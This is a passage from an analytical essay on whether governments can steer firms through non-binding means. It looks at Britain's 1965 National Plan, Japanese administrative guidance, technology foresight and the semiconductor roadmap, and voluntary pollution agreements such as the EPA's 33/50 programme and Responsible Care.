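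Brown defended the target almost to the end. On 28 June 1966 he told Parliament that the Plan "remains the basis of the Government's economic strategy", and two days later he said that industrialists should continue to aim at its objectives (Hansard (1966)). The following week he wrote to the prime minister, Harold Wilson, that he would tell the council that the targets now seemed less likely to be met on time (Brown (1966), published as *Failure of National Plan*). But he would not revise the growth target, because doing so would "raise problems of confidence in industry".

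Later that month the government froze wages and prices and made it harder to buy goods on credit. The Fabian Society (1967), a socialist research group, reported that these measures had stopped even the slow growth in output, and that a loss of business confidence was affecting investment and deepening the downturn. The Plan had assumed that by 1970 there would be 200,000 more jobs than workers. By December 1966, according to an MP's question in Hansard (1966), more than 500,000 people were unemployed. The government devalued the pound in November 1967, and growth to 1970 fell well short of 25 percent.

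The French example of the steel firm and the carmaker helps to show how the July measures affected the Plan. Each firm gains 4 if both build and loses 4 if it builds alone, so a steel firm that is 60 percent sure the carmaker will build goes ahead. If the steel firm also loses 4 when the government cuts demand before the mill opens, and the two risks are independent, it has to be more than 83 percent sure that the government won't make cuts. After two July packages in a row, few managers can have been that sure.

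Another ministerial assurance was unlikely to help, because Brown, like the French planners, plainly wanted firms to invest, and so they had reason to discount his figures. In his essay, first published in 1965, Brunner called the Plan "largely a confidence trick" and thought that anything that undermined belief in its objectives would be fatal.

Defenders of the Plan can rightly reply that a currency crisis was the immediate cause of its end. The Fabian Society argued that the July measures came from a loss of confidence in sterling rather than excess demand. Industry had cooperated, and there is no sign that private firms brought the Plan down by refusing to follow it. Even the Conservative opposition had decided to accept a motion welcoming it.

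But the Plan itself was supposed to correct the balance of payments. Brown had named this as its first objective and said that everything else depended on it. The Plan needed exports to grow by 5¼ percent a year, which he called its central challenge. Brunner had warned that balance of payments trouble was a more serious threat than any industry missing its target, and he later argued for giving up the existing exchange rate. O'Hara adds that ministers rejected devaluation in 1964 mainly because they thought it would not work without an industrial shake-out, which they wanted to plan. Their faith in planning was therefore one reason they kept the exchange rate that made the Plan fail.

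The episode provides little evidence on whether such plans lead firms to do more than they otherwise would. Only ten months passed between the Plan's publication and the July measures, while a new chemical plant or power station could take five years to build. Even if the Plan had persuaded hundreds of firms to invest more, few results would have appeared before the government changed course. The episode better supports the narrower claim that firms have little reason to rely on a growth target when the government that set it may have to work against it.

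### Requests from officials who issued licences

Japanese officials had much more leverage when they made a request. They used "administrative guidance", which *Competition in Japan* (Porter and Sakakibara, 2004) defines as government intervention not backed by specific laws. From the 1950s the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) used guidance to help set production volumes for steel, paper, textiles and fertiliser, and it let firms form cartels to carry out that guidance. *Fair Trade Commission vs. MITI*, a legal study, lists guidance among the ways cartels became widely legal or tolerated after the Allied occupation ended in 1952.

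A steelmaker could legally ignore such a request, but it might need the same ministry's approval to import coal or to get the foreign currency to pay for it. In 1961 the government still restricted imports of 474 classes of goods, and from 1956 to 1972 a company needed approval to enter the petrochemical industry. Guidance therefore combined convening with an implicit threat, much like French planning when the state still rationed capital.

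In the best-known dispute, in 1965, the ministry told Sumitomo Metals to cut steel production and the company refused. In the usual account, officials threatened to reduce the coking coal that Sumitomo could import, and it gave in. Miwa and Ramseyer (2002), in *Capitalist Politicians, Socialist Bureaucrats?*, argue that Sumitomo actually won and that later scholars mistook the ministry's face-saving press releases for fact. Neither version shows that a request alone worked, because Sumitomo either gave in to the threat or won despite it.

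In *Evaluating Administrative Guidance and Cartels in Japan (1957-1988)*, Weinstein (1995) examined three decades of guidance and cartels meant to coordinate cuts in sales and capacity and to encourage higher prices. If firms had restrained themselves as asked, both their prices and their margins over cost should have risen. According to Porter and Sakakibara's summary of the results, prices generally rose only slightly and margins did not change.

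This is the strongest evidence from Japan that guidance produced little restraint. But officials often allowed cartels in recessions, when margins tend to fall anyway, so a cartel that prevented a fall could look as if it had done nothing. Still, individual industries fit the general result. When the government tried in the mid-1980s to replace old textile looms with fewer new ones, capacity rose because the new looms could weave more. In the early 1960s, the ministry wanted the carmakers to form three groups, each specialising in certain kinds of car. The companies refused, and new firms, including Honda, entered the market.

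Guidance had more success when officials asked for something that probably suited all the firms. Tyre makers cut truck and bus tyre varieties from 167 to 58 with official encouragement. Each maker could then produce longer runs of fewer types, and gave up little if its rivals did the same.

Other scholars credit the ministry with helping firms expand. Officials met managers and academics in deliberation councils, standing committees that discussed where an industry was heading. These meetings could in principle solve the same coordination problem as the French commissions. The economist Takafusa Nakamura, whom Miwa and Ramseyer quote and dispute, held that the ministry's leadership enabled firms to "make daring investments in plant and equipment". The political scientist Chalmers Johnson based his theory of the "developmental state" on the Japanese case.

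Miwa and Ramseyer answer that officials never had large enough subsidies or penalties to change what firms did. They assume that few firms would follow an unprofitable instruction unless forced. That assumption is reasonable for a steelmaker told to cut output, but it is less useful against the case for the councils, because when firms need to coordinate, one may gain by following advice to invest even without a subsidy or threat.

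Evidence that the councils had this effect is harder to find. Porter and Sakakibara found that the industries in which Japan led the world, such as video recorders, robots and fax machines, had mostly been left alone by the government or had rejected its guidance. They also cite work by Richard Beason and Weinstein, which found that subsidies, loans, tax breaks and trade protection between 1955 and 1990 went disproportionately to slow-growing sectors. Governments tend to help industries that are already in trouble, so this pattern does not prove that intervention slowed their growth. It also doesn't measure what managers learned in council meetings, and nobody has isolated the investment that the councils added. But these findings make it hard to credit the ministry with Japan's most successful exports.

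### A target of doubled capacity

The Japanese government's ten-year plan of 1960 called for industrial capacity to double by 1970. According to Kindleberger, each "highly aggressive competitor" responded by doubling its own capacity in a single year, which led to serious inflation. The Japanese firms were apparently so confident of growth that they did not want to wait, whereas British planners had trouble convincing firms to expect it.

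Suppose five rival firms each have a capacity of 20 in a market of 100, and all expect the market to reach 200 in ten years. If they expand in step with demand, each adds about 7 percent a year. But a firm that doubles at once can take the new customers before its rivals are ready, so each firm risks losing them if it waits. If all five double in the first year, they can produce 200 for a market of about 107, and nearly half of their capacity is idle. They also bid for the same machinery and workers at the same time, which pushes up prices.

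A government cannot prevent this race by making its forecast more accurate. In the example the forecast is exactly right, and the firms race because they trust it. Without it, some would have doubted that demand would double and built more slowly. As in France, the target also did not specify which firm should build. Rivals could settle that by dividing up the market, but then customers would pay for the orderly expansion. Kindleberger thought the outcome depended on temperament, and that the danger in France was that firms would use the national target as a reason to keep their existing shares.

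His account of Japan is one sentence long and gives no figures for any firm. Japan was already in an investment boom when the government adopted the plan, so many companies would have expanded quickly without it. The episode is therefore better evidence that a shared forecast can speed up a race than of how much this one did.

Early building is not always a waste. Brunner recalls that British carmakers expanded in the late 1950s against the advice of component suppliers, who expected the new plants to stand half empty. The threat of surplus capacity, together with tax cuts, brought car prices down, and demand then grew enough to fill the factories. Car buyers gained from the rivalry, even if some of the companies would have preferred a slower pace. The case for slowing a race is stronger when moving too fast harms people other than the firms and their customers. Japan's government soon began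 to publish a different kind of forecast, based on surveys asking experts when particular technologies would arrive.

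## Government technology foresight, 1970 to the 2010s

In 1971 the Japanese government published a survey that asked experts when 644 developments in science and technology would arrive. The experts expected a worldwide network for booking travel and hotels by 1980, and solar cell materials that convert more than a fifth of sunlight into electricity by 1984. Japan has repeated the exercise about every five years since, and many other governments have tried similar ones.

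Technology foresight gives firms expectations and contacts but, unlike an indicative plan, sets no targets. A Japanese electronics firm could read in the survey when experts thought a technology would be ready, and in countries that ran foresight through panels, a firm could also meet researchers and officials. Ministers avoid having to defend a target, as George Brown had to in 1966, but any effect on firms is harder to find because there is no target to measure their actions against. Governments still commission documents of this kind, including the International AI Safety Report, so it matters whether firms acted on the earlier ones.

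### Asking the experts twice

The Japanese surveys use the Delphi method. The organisers write a list of topics, such as a treatment that stops cancer from spreading, and ask a large group of experts to estimate when each will become reality and rate its importance. They then send out the same questions again with the median date and the range covering the middle half of the answers, and each expert can keep or change their first answer. Organisers can repeat this until the answers settle, but *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* (Yokoo, 2011) describes only two rounds in each Japanese survey.

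Suppose five experts first answer 1985, 1990, 1992, 2000 and 2015. The median is 1992 and the answers span 30 years. After seeing the results, the outliers move towards the middle, and the new answers are 1988, 1990, 1992, 1998 and 2003. The median is still 1992, but they now span only 15 years. The group looks much more certain, although its members may have learned nothing new about the technology except what the others think.

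Yokoo and Koshiba, in *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight*, measured this effect in a later Japanese survey. The second round narrowed the range of dates for about half of the topics and delayed the expected date by two or three years for about a fifth. That may be an improvement if experts who knew less deferred to those who knew more, but the method can hide a minority view that is right. In the survey published in 1997, experts expected researchers to be able to clone livestock from body cells by 2015. Scottish researchers announced that they had cloned Dolly the sheep just after the experts had filled in the questionnaire.

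### How often the experts were right

Yokoo reports that about 70 percent of the topics in the first five surveys had come true, fully or partly, by the end of 2009. The Institute for Future Engineering's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011) reports the two groups separately, using assessments made about 20 years after each survey. For the first survey, 28 percent of topics had come true fully and 36 percent partly. For the fifth, published in 1992, 10 percent had come true fully and 58 percent partly.

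The later experts were not necessarily worse at forecasting, because they had a harder job. Near-term topics made up 24 percent of the first survey and less than 2 percent of the fifth. Later surveys also asked more often when a technology would be in widespread use, which is difficult to judge. But "partly" can describe very different amounts of progress. For example, the assessors decided that artificial intelligence that mimics the brain's thought process had partly arrived by the end of 2009.

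There is less evidence on whether the predicted dates were right, which matters to a firm deciding when to invest. The assessors did not compare predicted years with actual ones, because they often could not say exactly when a development had happened. Individual topics show large errors in both directions. Experts in 1977 expected a way to prevent the spread of cancer by 1993, and each later survey gave a later date, reaching 2023 in the ninth. Thirteen topics from the fifth survey were at least partly realized more than five years early, nine of them in medicine or the life sciences.

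A forecast could be right about what people would want and still mislead a manufacturer about which technology to build. Another technology had taken over in around 30 percent of the failed topics in the fourth and fifth surveys. For example, experts expected an international network based on ISDN, a digital telephone standard, by 2004. They were right that people would want to send data around the world, but a company that had built ISDN equipment for that market would have sold less than it hoped.

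*Corporate Foresight in Japan* (Yoda 2013) reports a 2012 survey that asked 401 large Japanese firms whether they used government forecasts. Only 54 replied, and on average they spent about twice as much on research as the firms that did not. Among those that replied, 54 percent used the national Delphi survey and 90 percent used a technology roadmap from the economy ministry. If none of the other firms used the Delphi survey, the share among all 401 would be only 7 percent. "Use" is also a weak test of influence, since it includes citing a forecast to support a project the company has already chosen.

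### Britain's fifteen panels

The British government launched its Technology Foresight Programme in 1994 to tie publicly funded science more closely to wealth creation. The main account of its early results is *Science Shaping the Future?* (1997), a review by POST, Parliament's science office. A steering group under the Chief Scientific Adviser set up 15 panels for sectors such as chemicals, transport and financial services. Each panel reviewed markets and technologies, held workshops and ran a Delphi survey. In 1995 the panels published more than 360 recommendations, and the steering group drew 27 general priorities from them.

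Design Week's *Showing little foresight* reported that the research cost £1.6 million and consulted over 10,000 people. POST, which also counted officials' time and consultants, estimated the cost at more than £6 million, and thought the unpaid time of everyone involved was probably worth more than that. The Delphi survey was the least popular part. The government had made it compulsory, many participants found it cumbersome, and the panels made little use of the results.

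POST found wide agreement that the programme had improved contacts between academics and industry, and between companies. The government also claimed a large influence on the research councils, the public bodies that fund British science, and pointed out that much of their spending now matched the programme's priorities. POST replied that this "would probably have happened anyway" and that the real effect was at the margins. The councils reported to the government office that ran the programme, so their response is weak evidence of how private firms act when no one has authority over them.

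Firms were supposed to turn the priorities into products. Many had taken part in the panels, but POST reported a perception that the message was not reaching the boardrooms of large companies, and was not reaching smaller companies at all. An industrial scientist who spent a year on a panel probably gained useful contacts, but the directors who approved the company's budget had not served on the panel, and a national list of promising technologies gave them little reason to change the budget.

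Companies and universities responded more readily to money. From 1995 the government offered £40 million over three years for joint research on the programme's priorities. It received more than 500 applications in the first round and could fund 24. These applications may not show much interest in foresight itself, because researchers will usually find a way to describe their work as a priority when there is a grant for it. The list of priorities could also do harm. POST thought nanotechnology's absence from it had been a fatal handicap when nanotechnology projects competed for support.

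The Royal Society had asked for an independent appraisal and a cost-benefit analysis before anyone repeated the programme. Supporters often relied on weaker evidence. Stewart, who had designed the programme, suggested in *One, two, three* that foresight had helped Britain attract over 40 percent of inward investment into the European Union, but Britain also offered investors the English language and flexible labour laws. At a discussion summarised by the Foundation for Science and Technology (2000), one participant said it was easier to point to people making a lot of money than to prove causation. Another speaker had got a brief overview of American science more cheaply, by phoning a friend in the United States.

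### What later evaluators could find

The government began a second cycle in 1999 and a third in 2002. Officials initially wanted to evaluate the second cycle's results with indicators. They settled for a less intrusive approach because the participants were unpaid volunteers who might object, according to Cassingena Harper (2013), in *Impact of technology foresight*. The third cycle replaced the broad panels with separate projects on subjects such as flooding and drug addiction, aimed mostly at government departments.

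Researchers at the University of Manchester evaluated the third cycle in 2006, using a formal study and evidence from stakeholders and the project teams. *The impact of foresight on innovation policy-making* (Havas, Schartinger and Weber, 2010) summarises the results. The evaluators found that the projects had brought new combinations of people together and had influenced some public research, mostly by adding new work to existing programmes. They found only anecdotal evidence of effects on industry, mainly from participants who had found the events interesting. Companies had played a smaller part in this cycle, and they rarely publish documents that would show whether their research had been influenced.

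Two years later the programme's own office commissioned a review from the London School of Economics. In *The impact and value of the Foresight research programme*, Dunleavy, Bastow and Tinkler (2008) examined eight projects, interviewing 50 people and running web surveys. They also searched the web, government and university sites and the press for references to each report, and coded what they found. This is a better design than interviews alone because the references did not depend on anyone's opinion of the programme, although it measures attention more directly than conduct.

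Projects on flooding and obesity had the most effect. Civil servants told the reviewers that the flooding project had partly influenced the Treasury's decision to raise spending on flood risk to £800 million a year. Effects on companies were "somewhat patchy". The project with the clearest commercial purpose, on new uses of the electromagnetic spectrum, ranked last on every kind of evidence. The Manchester evaluators had also found its results disappointing. The trade ministry had invited research proposals in the area but received fewer than it expected, perhaps because the technology was not ready for the market.

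Participants' reports need checking, because people who volunteer for a foresight panel tend to think such panels worthwhile, and some benefit from the programme's good name. In the London review, academics said that foresight work on a CV helped with later grant applications. A researcher also said that the Department for Transport had used one project's scenarios in its business planning, but the reviewers could not find anyone at the department to confirm it. The researcher may well have been right, since officials change jobs, but most evaluations of foresight would have accepted the answer without checking.

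Even an honest and well-informed participant cannot know what would have happened without a foresight exercise. Havas and colleagues note that the experts who lead these exercises are often the ones who already advise ministries. If a minister adopts one of their ideas, it may have come from the exercise or from a conversation that would have taken place anyway. They quote an official view that some or all of the British programme's successes might have happened without it, perhaps later. They reply that a vision many people have worked out together is more likely to lead to action than the same idea in one person's head. This is plausible, and close to what Monnet believed about the French Plan, but none of the evaluations they review tests it.

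### Indirect effects and changed habits

Cassingena Harper reviewed evidence from thirteen countries and concluded that foresight usually affects innovation indirectly, through other policies. A foresight report has no budget of its own. Somebody has to read it, change a funding programme or a company strategy, and wait years for the research to produce results, and other causes affect the outcome at each step. In Luxembourg, for example, officials used foresight to choose subjects for public research when they expected research funding to grow sevenfold in eight years. If Luxembourg's research later flourished, most people would credit the extra money at least as much as the choice of subjects.

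No evaluation in the review conclusively demonstrated an effect on a country's innovation, competitiveness or products. The evaluations were few, many were light or partly self-reviews, and most looked at whether the exercise had run well, so the review does not show that foresight failed. It found some support for more modest uses, such as setting research priorities and getting people who rarely meet to reach a common view.

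For *Results and Impact of National Foresight-Studies*, Meissner surveyed the leaders of national foresight projects and received answers from 35 countries. He scored each country's latest exercise and found that countries with higher scores were also more innovative. But a country with strong research institutions can more easily run a good foresight exercise, so the correlation does not show that foresight caused the innovation. Meissner also found that national studies mattered less to companies, because they covered much more than any one company cared about. Companies used them to make contacts and to influence government policy.

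Because effects on spending and output are hard to trace, some evaluators prefer to look for behavioural additionality, the change in how an organisation works. Gök's *Evaluation of Behavioural Additionality of Innovation Policy* dates the term to 1995, when researchers objected to treating the firm as a black box. Suppose a company spends £10 million a year on research before and after it joins a foresight panel. Its input additionality, the extra money it spends because of the programme, is zero. If it also launches no more products than it otherwise would have, its output additionality is zero too. But it may now plan ten years ahead instead of three and share a laboratory with a university.

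The concept fits foresight well, but it still requires a comparison, because a company may have lengthened its plans for another reason, such as the arrival of a new director. Evaluators can also be tempted to cite changed attitudes when nothing else has changed. In a survey about Hungary's national programme of 1997–2001, the 62 respondents rated longer-term thinking and work across disciplines as its most important effects. They thought it had done little to influence the direction of research in industry or the public sector, which had been one of its aims. Better evidence came later, when passages from the programme's reports appeared in government strategies, sometimes word for word. Similar traces inside a company would be stronger evidence than participants' satisfaction, but outsiders seldom see them.

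### A timetable for smaller chips

The best case for foresight comes from the United States, which never had a national programme like Britain's or Japan's. Japanese companies had overtaken American ones in memory chips during the 1980s. In 1991 the White House science office and a federal advisory committee on semiconductors held a workshop, Micro Tech 2000, to work out what it would take to manufacture chips with features of 0.12 micrometres by 2000, about one generation ahead of the trend. The American industry association then took over the work and drew up a national roadmap, which it revised in 1994 and 1997. Companies from Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan joined at the end of the decade, and an international version continued until the mid-2010s.

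With each generation of chips, manufacturers shrink the features by about 30 percent, so that roughly twice as many transistors fit into the same area. They need new machines to print the patterns, new chemicals, and new ways to etch, clean and test the chips. Separate companies supply most of these, and each has to start work years before it can sell anything. The companies need to coordinate their timing, because a machine that is ready two years early has no customers and a late one can hold up a factory worth more than a billion dollars.

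Suppose a new generation of chips depends on ten suppliers, and each has a 90 percent chance of being ready in the year chip makers want to start. The chance that all ten will be ready is only 35 percent. If a common date and a list of technical requirements raise each supplier's chance to 98 percent, the chance for all ten rises to 82 percent. The roadmap provided these dates and requirements and listed the problems that nobody yet knew how to solve. It was much more specific than a national list of promising technologies, and the engineers who wrote it worked for the companies that would use it.

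Until the mid-1990s, a new generation arrived about every three years. After that, the leading manufacturers introduced one about every two years. The table compares the dates in the 1994 roadmap with the years when leading companies began production.

| Feature size (micrometres) | Date in the 1994 roadmap | Start of production |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 1995 | 1995 |
| 0.25 | 1998 | 1997 |
| 0.18 | 2001 | 1999 |
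| 0.13 | 2004 | 2001 |

The industry therefore sped up by running ahead of its own timetable. If the roadmap had worked simply by getting everyone to keep to the same dates, the three-year interval would have continued. One explanation is that each chip maker expected its rivals to aim for the published date and tried to beat it. The Japanese firms that doubled their capacity in a year had treated their government's target in much the same way. The roadmap may have made it easier for chip makers to compete this way, because suppliers knew which technical steps came next even when the dates were moved earlier.

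Competition could also explain much of the change without any roadmap. Demand for personal computers was booming in the 1990s, Intel faced a serious rival in AMD, and South Korean and Taiwanese manufacturers were catching up. Smaller features let a chip maker sell faster chips and fit more of them on each silicon wafer, so it had a strong incentive to shrink features quickly. Chip makers had also been doing this for decades before anyone published a national roadmap.

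The effect of public money is easier to isolate. In 1987 fourteen American companies formed Sematech, a research consortium to which the Defense Department contributed about $100 million a year. Sematech spent much of its budget helping American equipment makers, the suppliers that the roadmap was meant to guide. The federal payments ended in 1996, but the two-year pace lasted well into the following decade, and foreign manufacturers that had never received Sematech money kept up. So the industry did not need a continuing American subsidy to maintain the pace, although the earlier spending may have left it with better suppliers.

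No similar comparison is possible for the roadmap, because anyone could read it and so no group of chip makers went without it. The best sign of its value is that companies kept lending engineers to the work for more than twenty years after the government's workshop, and competitors abroad asked to join. The roadmap probably helped suppliers be ready on time, and so contributed somewhat to the faster pace, but competition may well have contributed more.

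The government played a small, early part in this by bringing together companies that already wanted to make smaller chips. Each company gained when its suppliers met the common date. By the early 1990s governments were also asking companies to cut pollution, which usually cost them money and mostly benefited other people.

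## Voluntary agreements on pollution, cars and food, 1990 to 2020

Economists often attribute voluntary cuts in pollution to regulatory threat, which is firms' expectation that a law will follow if voluntary action fails. Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, modelled the bargain between a regulator and a polluter who both know that a law may be passed.

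Segerson and Miceli show that when a regulator threatens a single firm with a law that may not pass, there is always a voluntary agreement that leaves both better off than waiting for the law. Suppose the law would cost the firm 10 and has a 60 percent chance of passing if the firm refuses to act. Refusing costs the firm 6 on average, so it will accept voluntary effort costing up to 6 if the regulator drops the law in return. A firm that can choose its own methods might make the full cut the law requires for 7. If costs rise in proportion to the cut, spending 6 achieves about 86 percent of it. Waiting for the law achieves 60 percent of the cut on average, which the firm could deliver voluntarily for 4.2. Both sides therefore do better with any agreement between 60 and 86 percent.

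The size of the cut depends on how likely the law is. At a 70 percent chance, the firm would pay the whole 7 and make the same cut the law would require. At 20 percent, it would spend no more than 2, which buys less than a third of that cut. The size also depends on who bargains better. If the firm does, it will offer barely more than the public could have expected from waiting for the law.

When several firms are involved, each would like the others to make the effort. Suppose a threatened law has an expected cost of 6 for each of five firms, and the regulator will drop it if the industry as a whole makes an effort costing 15. If three firms spend 5 each, none of them wants to leave, because the agreement would then fail and the firm would again face an expected cost of 6. The other two avoid the law without paying anything. *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2000)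 models a threatened emissions tax and also finds that some firms have reason to join even though others free-ride. Such an agreement may be harder to sustain among close rivals, since the firms that stay out have lower costs.

There is some evidence that firms respond to the threat of regulation. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) used membership of conservation groups to measure how likely regulation was, and found that a greater threat led firms to release fewer toxic chemicals. But membership is an indirect measure, and places with many conservationists may also attract cleaner firms or put pressure on firms in other ways.

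### When a pledge replaces a law

In Segerson and Miceli's bargain, the regulator gives up the law only in exchange for a worthwhile cut in pollution. A firm may do better by making a small promise before anyone asks. Suppose the law would cost the firm 10, and spending 1 on a visible programme lowers the chance of the law from 60 to 40 percent. The firm's expected cost, including the programme, falls from 6 to 5. But the public is worse off, even though the firm has reduced its pollution. There is now a 40 percent chance of the full cut and a 60 percent chance of only a seventh of it, so the expected cut falls from 60 to about 49 percent of the full cut.

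*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) reports experiments in which fairly modest voluntary programmes made voters, environmental activists and government officials less inclined to seek strict regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry joined, which convenors usually regard as a success. The experiments measured what people wanted, not whether legislatures passed fewer laws. However, Böhringer and Rutherford report that campaigns for voluntary agreements led several rich countries to suspend plans for a carbon dioxide tax.

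Delaying a law is not always harmful. *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, a theoretical paper from 2017, finds that letting firms regulate themselves causes delay but also saves administrative costs. A weaker promise today might be worth more than a law that is badly designed or takes ten years to pass. The danger is greater when the threat of a law weakens before the promise falls due. A firm that agreed to effort costing 6 when the chance of a law was 60 percent has little reason to finish the work if the government loses interest and the chance falls to 20 percent.

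### Seventeen toxic chemicals

In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wrote to the chief executives of the 600 companies that released the most of 17 toxic chemicals, asking for cuts without making an explicit threat. It later wrote to several thousand more companies. The programme, called 33/50, aimed to cut national releases from their 1988 level by 33 percent by 1992 and 50 percent by 1995. In *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?*, Vidovic and Khanna (2011) report that about 1,300 companies joined, accounting for over 60 percent of the 1988 releases. None had to promise a particular cut, and a company could drop out without penalty. Members received certificates and a mention in the agency's reports. The EPA also called participation "enforcement neutral" (quoted in Innes and Sam, 2008), meaning that inspectors would neither be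 more lenient with companies that joined nor pay extra attention to those that refused.

By the EPA's count, the country reached the 50 percent goal in 1994, a year early. Much of the decline had other causes. Bi and Khanna (2008) note in an early draft, *Impact of EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program on Toxic Releases*, that 28 percent of the fall between 1988 and 1995 came before the programme had properly begun. Companies had recently had to start publishing their releases in a national register, the Toxics Release Inventory, and the bad publicity may have led some to act. Two of the 17 chemicals also damage the ozone layer, and an international treaty, the Montreal Protocol, required companies to phase them out by 1996. These two made up about 14 percent of the 1988 releases and fell by 86 percent, while the other fifteen fell by 40 percent, so the two account for roughly a quarter of the total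 reduction.

Economists have spent two decades trying to measure how much of the rest the programme caused. Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, studied the chemical industry from 1991 to 1993. After accounting for which kinds of firm joined, they found that participation significantly reduced releases. It also lowered firms' current return on investment but raised the profits that investors expected in the long run. The lower current return suggests that members were spending money and not just signing up.

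In a 2007 study of more industries over a longer period, Martina Vidovic and Neha Khanna (not the Khanna of the earlier paper) found that the effect disappeared once they accounted for cuts that participants had made before the programme and for trends that affected all firms. The programme measured progress from 1988, so a company that had already cut its releases by a third could join in 1991 and claim credit at once. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran (2006) excluded the two ozone-depleting chemicals and found that the programme reduced releases in some industries but not in others.

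All these studies counted a whole company as a participant, or assumed that all its plants were, even if only one plant had made a commitment. In Bi and Khanna's data, the companies that joined owned 5,832 plants, but only 1,033 of these took part. This error can hide a large effect. Suppose a company has six plants of equal size. One joins and cuts its releases by 30 percent, while the other five cut theirs by 10 percent, as do plants owned by companies that did not join. The company's total falls by about 13 percent, so a researcher comparing companies sees a difference of about 3 percentage points, although the difference between plants is 20.

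The published version of *Reassessment of the Impact of the EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program* (Bi and Khanna, 2012) compared plants and found that participants reduced their releases significantly faster than non-participants. The effect was smaller with company data, as the example would predict. The draft put the annual rate of reduction 35 percent higher at participating plants and also found an effect on the fifteen other chemicals. But the effect came from plants that joined in the first year. Plants that joined later did not cut their releases significantly more than plants that never joined.

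Vidovic and Khanna also used data on individual plants in their 2011 study, and found no effect. Their sample was 2,034 plants owned by 197 companies that had joined the programme, and they compared the plants that made their own commitment with those that did not. This comparison removes differences between companies, such as a greener board of directors. But it also removes the effect of most of what the programme offered, since the EPA gave its publicity to companies and not to plants. If a chief executive signed and then ordered cuts wherever they were cheapest, plants in both groups would have cut their releases and the study would show no effect.

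The programme therefore probably sped up reductions at some plants, mostly those of large polluters that joined early. This is uncertain because the early joiners had the most to gain from good publicity and some had already started making cuts. These comparisons also can't detect the effect of a general fear of regulation, which would have led plants outside the programme to make cuts too. Some of the studies found that plants with more inspections or penalties under clean air law were more likely to join, even though the EPA may have been neutral about enforcement.

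### Five percent

Richard Morgenstern and William Pizer, economists at the research institute Resources for the Future, compared seven voluntary programmes in the United States, Europe and Japan. In the institute's magazine, Resources (2007), they reported effects of between zero and 28 percent. The 33/50 programme had by far the largest effect, but they warned that a recent study that excluded the ozone-depleting chemicals had linked participation to higher emissions. The other six programmes, which concerned energy use and climate change, all had effects under 10 percent, typically around 5 percent.

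Toxic chemicals may have been different for several reasons. People living near a plant can suffer directly from its releases, and a company may be able to capture the chemicals at the end of the process. In the 1990s, cutting carbon dioxide mostly meant using less energy, which firms already had reason to do because they paid for energy.

The incentives in the energy programmes varied widely. Climate Wise, an American programme, offered little beyond recognition. RFF's *The Performance of Voluntary Climate Programs* analyses it and another American scheme, and reports that neither changed participants' spending on fuel and electricity by more than 10 percent, and that the effect was probably below 5 percent. Denmark taxed carbon dioxide and refunded nearly all of the tax to energy-intensive firms that signed an agreement. These firms had to pay for an energy audit and carry out every measure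 that would pay for itself quickly enough, and any firm that broke the agreement had to repay the whole refund. Analysts estimated reductions of 2 to 8 percent, and the higher figure came from a small number of firms.

Surprisingly, such different incentives produced very similar results. Part of the reason may be that Denmark's agreements required only measures that were close to profitable anyway. In Britain, industries signed climate change agreements in return for a large cut in their energy tax, and their emissions soon fell well below the targets. Firms that missed a target could buy emission permits from those that had beaten one, but permits were cheap and few firms traded them. Permits should have been expensive if the targets were hard to meet, so most firms could evidently meet them without much effort.

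Incentives did clearly increase the number of firms that joined. If members cut their emissions by 5 percent and account for a fifth of an industry's emissions, the industry's emissions fall by 1 percent. If a tax refund raises the members' share to nine tenths, they fall by 4.5 percent. Morgenstern and Pizer concluded that voluntary programmes are reasonable where a law lacks support or will take years, but found it hard to argue for them where the public wants major changes in behaviour. *The Effectiveness of Voluntary Environmental Programs* states more directly that deep cuts in pollution require mandatory rules.

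### The chemical industry's own programme

By then, chemical companies had organised their own programme. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the whole industry's reputation suffered. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 percent to 14 percent over the decade to 1990. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association responded with Responsible Care, which it made a condition of membership. The programme had ten principles and six codes containing over a hundred management practices. Companies were required to keep reducing their waste, but the programme set no target for the size of the reductions.

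Each company sent the association an annual assessment of its own progress, signed by its chief executive. In its first years, the programme did not require outside checks of these reports, and the association expelled nobody. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association relied on embarrassment, best practice and many meetings to influence companies.

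King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, examined whether this was enough, using data on 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business. Companies that joined started out dirtier than their sector's average. In the simpler statistical models, they then improved more slowly than non-members. In models that allow for fixed differences between companies, the gap was no longer significant, partly because these models estimate the effect only from the few companies that joined or left during the period. None of the models showed members improving faster.

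The industry's total toxic emissions, weighted in the same way, fell by nearly half over the decade. Members improved steadily, but no faster after 1990 than before, while non-members began to improve faster. Data on members alone could therefore have made Responsible Care look effective. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention towards companies outside it. Membership may also have given companies less reason to prevent accidents, because they could point to it if one happened. A later paper, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, estimated that joining raised plants' toxic air pollution by about 16 percent compared with similar plants outside the programme.

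King and Lenox contrast this with the American nuclear industry, which set up its own safety institute after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. The institute inspected its members' power plants and twice showed its findings to the government regulator, which ordered one plant to shut down. Operators knew that a poor report could reach a regulator with the power to close their plants. The industry also had few companies, and regulation limited competition between them. King later wrote in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes tend to rely on impartial checks and on outside pressure from government or campaigners. Responsible Care later brought in outside auditors.

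### Carmakers before and after a law

European car manufacturers allow an unusually direct comparison between a promise and a law, because they first made a promise on carbon dioxide emissions and later came under a law. In 1998 their association promised the European Commission that new cars sold in the European Union would emit an average of 140 grams per kilometre by 2008, a quarter less than in 1995. Japanese and Korean manufacturers made the same promise for 2009. The Commission had made clear that it would propose a law if manufacturers missed these targets.

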